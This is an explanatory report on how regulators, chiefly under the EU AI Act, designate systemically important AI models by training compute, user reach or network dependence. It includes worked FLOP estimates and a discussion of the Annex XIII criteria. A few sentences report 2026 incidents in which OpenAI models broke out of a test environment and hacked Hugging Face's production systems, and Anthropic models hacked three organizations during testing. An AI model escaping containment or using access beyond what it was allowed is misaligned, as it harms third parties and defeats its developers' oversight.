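# Designating systemically important AI models and agent infrastructure by training compute or by network dependence

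## What designation is for, and two reasons an AI service can matter

Designation is a formal decision, or a legal presumption, that places an AI model or a company under extra duties because of its importance. Banking supervisors have long kept lists of institutions whose collapse would cause widespread harm, and the European Union now applies a similar idea to AI. Its AI Act requires some transparency from all providers of general-purpose models, but only providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must also manage large-scale risks. The main test for that class is the amount of computation used in training, and a model is presumed to qualify above 10^25 operations. The number of users is a secondary test. A regulator could instead map which services depend on which suppliers and designate the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage.

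Regulators designate because they cannot examine everything. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gained the power in August 2026 to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible at 36 people, while *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38. The Commission's own figures, in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, are more than 140 staff in all and over 40 in the AI safety unit. These counts probably cover different things, but on any of them a few dozen specialists are responsible for thousands of models and services. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 people in the compliance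 and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but even that many would have to choose which models and services to examine.

So which models and services should carry extra duties? The answer depends on what the regulator is afraid of.

### The parts of an AI service, and how to draw them

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its provider is the company that develops it and offers it to others. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. The AI Act's figure of 10^25 is a count of these operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

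Most people now use models through larger systems. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant to change a flight. The assistant is an agent, software in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. To see which seats are free, the agent calls a tool server, a service that gives agents access to data or actions, often over a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An orchestrator may sit between them, splitting the work among models, agents and tools and routing the calls. An orchestrator that does little besides routing is called a gateway.

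An analyst can draw all this as a network in which each service or supplier is a node. A directed edge is an arrow from a supplier to a service that needs it, which is the direction a failure would travel. Each edge has a weight from 0 to 1, equal to the share of the service's work that is lost if the supplier fails completely. If rebooking makes up 70% of what the airline's assistant does, and rebooking is impossible without the seat data, the edge from the tool server to the assistant has a weight of 0.7. The tool server may itself need a rented cloud host to run. The assistant then depends indirectly on that host too, and the airline may not know this.

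Such edges exist between well-known companies. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on mapping the industry, Cen gave the example of the French developer Mistral, which uses Google Cloud's infrastructure. Cen complained that several organizations have charted the companies, but the relationships between them remain largely unexplored.

### Danger from capability and danger from dependence

A model can be dangerous because of what it can do, even if hardly anyone uses it. The American company Anthropic gave about 150 organizations an early version of Claude Mythos starting in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It limited access because the model was so good at finding flaws in software, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Defenders can repair the flaws they find, but attackers can use them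 to break in. A week-long outage of the preview would have inconvenienced about 150 organizations, whereas a criminal group that obtained the model could have harmed people who had never heard of it.

The later releases separate capability from use even more clearly. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presented two products built on one model. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the split, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for the Mythos version. The two products share the same training but differ greatly in how many people use them and what a user can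 get them to do.

A model's capabilities can cause harm even if it has no customers. Stan recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, according to McNeil, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organizations during testing.

Danger from dependence arises when much else stops or goes wrong if a service fails, even if the service itself is technically simple. Cen illustrates this with a well-known cartoon in which all of modern digital infrastructure rests on one small project that somebody in Nebraska has maintained, without thanks, for years. An equivalent for agents might be a tool server, run by three people, that checks whether a postal address exists. It contains no impressive model, and nobody could use it as a weapon. But if the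 ordering agents of several hundred shops, insurers and parcel firms will not complete a transaction without a valid address, an afternoon's outage stops all of them. Wrong answers could be worse, since the agents would carry on and send parcels to the wrong places.

Finance also has services like the address checker. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments sought guidance on recognizing important institutions, and staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote it. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) singles out firms that clear and settle other people's trades. These firms are important because nobody else can take over their work at once.

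One model can raise both concerns, as a leading model does when millions of people and thousands of businesses depend on it. The regulator still has to distinguish between them, because they call for different measures. Capability calls for tests of what the model can do and limits on who may use it, while dependence calls for spare suppliers, warning of outages and a plan for restoring service. These measures can conflict. The EU can bar a company that breaks the AI Act from its market, and if the worry is what a model can do, removing it makes people safer. But if hospitals and payment firms have built on the model, removing it overnight causes the failure that a regulator concerned with dependence was trying to prevent.

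### Systemic risk, cascades and common causes

The term "systemic risk" is older than the AI Act, and its meaning had changed by the time the Act adopted it. *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines it in finance as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. The failure of one bank hurts its shareholders, but an event is systemic if most banks fail together or if payments and credit become unavailable to everyone. The IMF, BIS and FSB also require that the disruption be able to seriously harm the real economy, outside finance.

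The AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the chain of products built on a model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this ties a property of systems to the abilities of single models, whereas research on finance has looked at how the parts interact. They warn that a compute threshold may miss small AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that few people have built into anything. They accept that a legislator may have good reasons for a narrow rule, such as sparing small firms or concentrating enforcement on the most likely sources of trouble, but they object to treating that rule as the definition of the risk. That seems right, and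 it leaves room for a second list based on other criteria.

Whole systems can fail in two ways that require different data. One is a cascade, in which failure passes along links from one node to the next. In Kaufman and Scott's banking example, Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B defaults on its debt to Bank C, and so on. The chain ends when it reaches a bank with enough capital to absorb the loss.

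A count of links can badly overstate the damage from a failure if the links are weak or the nodes have reserves. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. On a diagram of the network, its failure would have looked catastrophic. Government insurance covered all the creditors, so the losses never spread, but congressional staff worked out what would have happened without the rescue. If creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have become insolvent, while a loss of ten cents would have made none insolvent. Kaufman and Scott were writing before 2008, and their evidence should not reassure anyone about banks today.

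For an AI service, the closest equivalent to capital is a replacement. If the airline's orchestrator can switch to a second model within seconds, a failure of the first model doesn't spread. Substitutability is how fully, how fast and at what cost users can replace a failed supplier. Kaufman and Scott observe that the faster a shock travels, the more protection has to be in place beforehand. A software call fails in well under a second, which leaves no time to find an alternative.

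In a common-cause failure, many services fail at once because they share a supplier or a flaw. The IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, quotes engineering standards that define such failures as having the same direct cause, occurring close together in time, and not being consequences of one another. If the seat-data server goes down and six airlines' assistants stop rebooking, that is a common-cause failure, because no airline's failure caused another's. If a travel agency's agent then stops because it relies on one of those assistants, and a corporate expenses system stops because it relies on the agency, those later failures are a cascade. Real events can combine the two. *Analysis of cascading probabilistic common cause failures* models such a case, in which one cause knocks out several components with different probabilities and their failures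 then cause others.

To estimate the common-cause part, a regulator mostly needs to know who uses the supplier directly. To estimate the cascade part, it also needs to know who relies on those users and how badly each would suffer. Kaufman and Scott judged that common shocks were more frequent than chain reactions in banking, at least in the short term. AI services may not follow the same pattern, since a small orchestrator may have no reserve of any kind.

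Common causes also make backups less effective, according to Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary. An airline that pays for two orchestrators, so that one can stand in for the other, gains little protection if both send their calls to the same model. Some shared causes do not appear in any contract. Hacker and colleagues describe models from different providers that fail in the same way because they were trained on similar data or have similar designs. A map of suppliers alone would show those providers as independent, because no edge connects them.

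### The steps of a designation

Designating by compute and designating by dependence involve the same sequence of choices. The 2009 guidance for finance covers most of them. The order matters because later calculations don't correct an early mistake.

1. Say what harm is meant. The FSB is concerned with institutions whose distress would significantly disrupt the wider financial system and economic activity. An AI regulator has to be as definite: help for attackers, loss of control over a model, hours of lost service, or something else.

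2. Choose the unit. It could be a model, a company or a single service. The G20 wanted its guidelines to look at what institutions do, whatever their legal form, which is sensible advice for a field where one company may run a model, a gateway and a dozen tool servers.

3. Collect the data. Training compute is a figure that one provider can supply. Dependence is a fact about two parties, and Cen found that confidentiality clauses in contracts hide much of it.

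4. Score each candidate. The IMF, BIS and FSB recommend looking at size, substitutability and interconnectedness. For the largest banks, BIS's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) sets out a working method based on indicators. Network methods include centrality, a family of scores for a node's position, and DebtRank, which adds up the value lost as distress spreads from one failed node.

5. Set a cut-off. Importance comes in degrees and the law usually needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to use judgement about where the line goes. A precise public line tells companies where they stand. It also tells them how to stay just below it, and the 2009 guidance stops short of very specific criteria partly for fear of such gaming.

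6. Check the result. A ranking that changes completely when one doubtful weight moves from 0.6 to 0.5 is a poor basis for legal duties. Past outages offer another test, if the records are good enough.

7. Decide. A score is evidence, and a designation is an official act with a named company at the other end. The regulator has to give reasons and be ready to defend them.

8. Review. Importance changes with circumstances, as the IMF, BIS and FSB stress, and in bad times failures at quite minor institutions can set off a general loss of confidence. Definitions can drift as well. Hacker and colleagues point out that if "systemic" means "among the most advanced", an older model can drop out of the class when a better one appears, although its risks and its users are the same as the day before.

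## Designating by training compute and reach under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines both the unit of designation and the harm. The unit is a single general-purpose model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training passed that figure. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It does not appear to have revised them in 2026.

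The harm is "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) ties to high-impact capabilities and to a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the required level rises as the leading models improve. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that this level is not fixed.

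Under Article 51(1), a model can enter the class in two ways (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Either it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act that July, but the Commission's consolidated text marks no changes in Article 51 or Article 52, which sets out the procedure.

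Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time the Act entered into force. Compute is attractive mostly for practical reasons, because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one figure, and a provider can estimate it before training begins.

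### Estimating the compute of two models

For many language models the Commission accepts a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

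Take two invented models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. Model L has 400 billion parameters and Model S has 70 billion.

- Model L: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold.
- Model S: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below it.

The Commission asks for compute estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would change neither result, since Model L would still be above the threshold with 30% less compute and Model S would still be below it with 30% more.

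A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If Model L trained for 66 days on 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at 40% of it, the result is again 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This method is useful when the rule of thumb doesn't fit. The rule is meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate their compute.

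The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. In the guidelines' worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, while one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

### What goes into the count

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning after the main training run and, if a provider merges several models or starts from an existing one, the compute used to train those models. Providers also have to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, meaning data produced by another model, unless that data is publicly accessible. This applies even to synthetic data the provider generated and then discarded.

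That last detail can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the provider of Model S had Model L write 8 trillion tokens of text and kept the best 2 trillion as part of the 15 trillion used in training. Writing text only requires running the model forwards, at about two operations per parameter per token, so the job took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 6.4 × 10^24 operations. Added to the original 6.3 × 10^24, this gives roughly 1.3 × 10^25, which puts Model S above the 10^25 threshold. The text the provider kept accounts for only 1.6 × 10^24 of the total, so Model S would have stayed below the threshold without the discarded text.

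Providers can leave out compute that did not directly improve the model, such as compute used for safety testing or for research that improved the model only through what staff learned. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers. The most generous exclusion applies to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model. The provider does not count the parent's training, so the total for Model S excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 operations spent on Model L.

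The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Further training therefore adds to the model's total compute, and a model that started below the threshold can cross it years later. On this reading, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably count as one model, since they are two products built on the same underlying model.

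A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for Model L would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company that exceeds the relevant limit when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the heavier duties and must notify the Commission itself.

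Under this relative test, a company could use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify Model L and still not count as a provider, even though that much compute would bring a new model into the class. The Commission defends the test by arguing that the same change takes more compute on a bigger model, but concedes that few modifications would pass it at present.

### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Because developers plan large training runs and reserve chips well ahead, the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total compute before the main run starts and to notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring the model's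 compute. The notification gives the compute figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider arrived at it.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception that presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, to show that the model is well behind the most capable models. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP probably has a better chance than one trained with 10^26.

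The Commission does not accept promised safeguards as grounds for the exception. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses the underlying risks, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. This makes the exception narrow. The obvious remaining argument is that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and few companies will want to say that about a product they are about to sell.

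The Commission must show the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file before rejecting its arguments. The heavier duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

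### Designation by decision, and the seven criteria

The Commission can designate a model that never crossed the compute threshold, and the duties then start when the provider learns of the decision. It can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but did not. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

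The Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which appear in full in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, either in floating-point operations or as indicated by other variables such as the estimated cost, time or energy consumption of training;
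- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind, and specific types of data such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
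- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, with a presumption that it does once the number of registered business users with access to it, counting only those established in the EU, reaches 10,000;
- (g) how many registered end users the model has.

The annex does not weight these criteria, and only (f) includes a number, so the Commission has a good deal of discretion. In its published answers to companies' questions, the Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive under (e), which matters for the models that power agents. The Commission can also amend the annex, and could perhaps add criteria about dependence.

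A provider whose model the Commission has designated under these criteria must wait at least six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

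### What the reach criteria count

Criterion (f) measures a model's reach by the number of registered businesses established in the Union that have access to it, even if they rarely use it. A freight company in Geneva, for example, does not count. At 10,000 such businesses, the law presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market, but not that it poses systemic risk. The Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

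Reaching 10,000 registered business users doesn't oblige the provider to notify anyone. According to the guidelines, only the compute threshold and a large enough modification of a high-impact model currently trigger that duty. Criterion (g), the number of registered end users, has no threshold, and it is unclear from the annex whether an end user must have registered with the model's provider or with a product built on the model.

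Both criteria count direct users. The airline with the rebooking assistant is one registered business user of the model behind it, whether the assistant depends entirely on the model or a few people in marketing use the model to write slogans. A travel agency whose agent relies on the airline's assistant is not counted, because it has no account with the model's provider. A model with 9,999 business users would therefore fall short of the presumption even if all of them were payment firms that could not operate without it, though 10,000 businesses using it only for slogans would be enough.

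*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out how to measure reach in practice. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type into a chatbot but not people whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Röttger and colleagues exclude such indirect exposure because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. They also leave out where a model is used, such as in a hospital or a financial system, although they acknowledge that this can create systemic risk too.

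Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering a model above a certain scale report its users each month. The count would include registered users who send more than a set number of requests, unregistered users identified by their internet addresses, and customers who connect their own software to the model. Such a customer may run an app with a million users, so it would report its users too. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys partly because most people don't know which version of a model they are using, and reject public figures such as download counts because they are too remote from actual use.

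Their scheme would reveal many users whom a count of business accounts misses, but it was not designed to measure how badly any of them would cope with an outage. They are concerned with bias, such as a slight political slant that matters little in one conversation but might shift public opinion across millions. They think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, and that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

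It is less clear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, which suggests that a model without those capabilities can't qualify, however popular it is. Recital 111 suggests the opposite, since it refers to high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Röttger and colleagues conclude that taking reach into account is legally feasible. The phrase "capabilities or an impact" in Article 51(1) supports that conclusion, but a provider designated only for its model's popularity would have a reasonable case in court.

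### The duties that follow

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, although many open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout its life, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

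These duties are suited to dangers that come from a model's capabilities. They don't require a provider to keep its service available or to help customers switch to another supplier during an outage.

Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the AI Office and the member states' representatives have judged adequate. Harmonised standards would give them a stronger legal position, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament keeps up to date.

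### The procedure in practice

Nobody outside the Commission can say exactly how many models are in the class. The available counts cover models estimated to exceed the threshold, and they differ. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) counted 12 "notable" models in April, citing the research group Epoch AI. A month later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) put the number above 30, also citing Epoch AI's data. An increase of more than 18 models in a month seems unlikely, so the counts probably use different selections. Both are second-hand, and neither shows how many of the models are on sale in the EU. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in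 the coming months. If they were right, the total by December is well above 30.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by decision under the AI Act, or to have published the list that Article 52 requires. Models above the compute threshold enter the class without a decision, so it may still have members. But without decisions, the seven criteria of Annex XIII remain untested. The EU designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, along with Reddit and Roblox (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That law regulates online services, so the designation covers the chatbot and not the models behind it.

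The threshold, too, was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July, and there has been no public sign of an amendment since. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave the criteria for systemic risk low priority. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

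The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

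Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first real test of the rules.

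## What compute and user counts capture and what they miss

So far, the compute threshold alone appears to have determined which models carry the heavier duties. In its main academic defence, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. They recommend it anyway because regulators need some way to decide which models to examine, and better measures are not available early enough.

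### The case for compute as a first filter

They connect compute to risk in three steps. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and people also rely on them more, so their mistakes matter more. Each of these correlations is imperfect, and the overall link between compute and risk is weaker than any single step.

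Compute has practical advantages that make up for this. A developer's estimate is easy to make and comes early enough for a regulator to require protection against theft during the training run. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler put the computing bill for a training run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level excludes most startups and academics. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a worse model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since a developer can train a model to do badly on the test and well at everything else.

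*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) ties several of these advantages to a period when developers made progress mainly through ever larger training runs. Such runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could see who was preparing one and roughly predict the result.

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. They compare it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of contamination, which studies the risk in detail only if a concentration exceeds a set level. For AI, the detailed study would consist of capability tests and risk assessments, which would determine the safeguards a model needs. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that there would ideally also be direct limits on risk. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur at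 most once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet reliably estimate risk in this way for an AI model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to test for them. They oppose compute thresholds, but their point is a good argument for having one, because a developer cannot avoid knowing roughly how much compute it has paid for.

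The AI Act only partly follows the filter design. A provider whose model crosses the threshold takes on all the heavier duties at once, with a narrow exception. Heim and Koessler still judged the Act mostly consistent with their proposal, and hoped codes of practice would match the safeguards to the test results.

### Efficiency, distillation and compute at the time of use

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, appeared before the AI Act's threshold took effect. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast for any fixed threshold. Better data, better training methods and distillation were making small models much stronger. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among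 models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. These comparisons use parameter counts, which are a poor guide to compute, so they support Hooker's conclusion less directly than they seem to.

Stronger evidence came that September, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the 10^26 operations that American proposals used as their threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full o1 in both subjects. Because that compares a newer small model with an older large one, it shows how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that compute no longer matters.

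The o1 method also changed how developers allocate compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, the large initial run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the stages after pretraining at 10 to 20% of the total and expected that share to grow. The EU counts these stages, so its rule accounts for the change better than the pretraining-only count Heim and Koessler recommended.

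The EU does not count the compute that customers use to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to this compute. Yet repeated attempts and longer reasoning can substitute for training. In the paper's example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take 10^24 in a system that samples many answers and reasons for longer. The second model is well below the EU threshold, and a customer may be the one who decides to use more compute per answer.

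*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. For Model L, the invented model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, that would be less than 3.6 × 10^23. A company would have to use over thirty times that much to reach the limit at which the Commission treats it as the provider of a modified model.

Regulators can update the threshold, but they have reasons to move it in both directions. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A model as capable as Model L would then take 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two, so the threshold would have to fall to keep catching such models. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. This brings smaller and smaller companies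 over any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. To deal with this, SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, included a second condition, that the compute used in training had cost at least $100 million.

A fixed threshold also gives the regulator more work over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A few dozen specialists could not examine that many models closely.

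The threshold could instead adjust automatically. Hooker proposes selecting the top 5 to 10% of models each year on an index of several measures, and Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model. Either would keep attention on the leading models, but older ones would drop out. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler report, today's largest model would fall below the one-tenth threshold in about 20 months, even if many hospitals were using it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews with continuing assessment by regulators and experts, which would at least give them a chance to notice such a case.

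Updating the threshold is a reasonable response to gradual gains in efficiency, but it doesn't account for compute used when the model runs, which training figures exclude. To capture that compute, the Commission needs its other criteria, particularly benchmarks, autonomy and access to tools.

### The argument from interactions

The complaint of Hacker and colleagues, that the Act can miss small but deeply embedded AI systems, would stand even if compute predicted capability perfectly. Their argument has three premises:

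1. Systemic risk is about how the parts of a system interact.
2. The AI Act ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
3. Less advanced models can also cause widespread harm. Hacker and colleagues cite image generators, well behind the frontier, that people use to make fake nude pictures, and ageing AI systems in banks that keep failing.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, makes a related objection that the compute thresholds depart significantly from the Act's original approach of regulating AI systems by the context of their use.

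The second premise depends on a phrase in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the phrase.

If a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, had to be found only in the most advanced models, almost no category would qualify, because older models can also help attackers to some extent.

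Under the second test, the most advanced models must pose significantly more risk than less advanced ones. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. A model would meet this test if it gave a would-be weapon maker much more help than its predecessors did, even if they gave some.

The third interpretation only requires the most advanced models to have the capability, even if older models have it too. Writing text would then count, and so would the harm from false or discriminatory text produced on a large scale.

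Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading like the third but think the second prevails. The second reading fits the Act's general definition of risk and a recital that describes systemic risk as increasing with capability. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

The second reading can exclude the larger of two risks. Suppose one risk causes expected losses of €40 million a year whether people use an old model or a new one, while another causes €1 million with the old model and €10 million with the new one. Only the second is systemic in the Act's sense, although the first is four times as large. The harm from an outage will often resemble the first, because it depends on who relies on the model and what they can switch to. People rely more on better models on average, but that is little help in judging how much they rely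 on any particular one.

Hacker and colleagues therefore want the law to define systemic risk broadly and to state separately which models carry the extra duties. The rule for choosing those models could still use a compute threshold, a benchmark score, a release date or the company's size.

So the argument does not defeat a compute threshold meant to find dangerous new capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, defended thresholds because such capabilities were expected to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If that is right, a threshold can miss an old model inside a bank and still serve its purpose. Evidence of the kind in the previous section could defeat this defense, by showing that small models acquire dangerous abilities before regulators have examined any larger model that has them.

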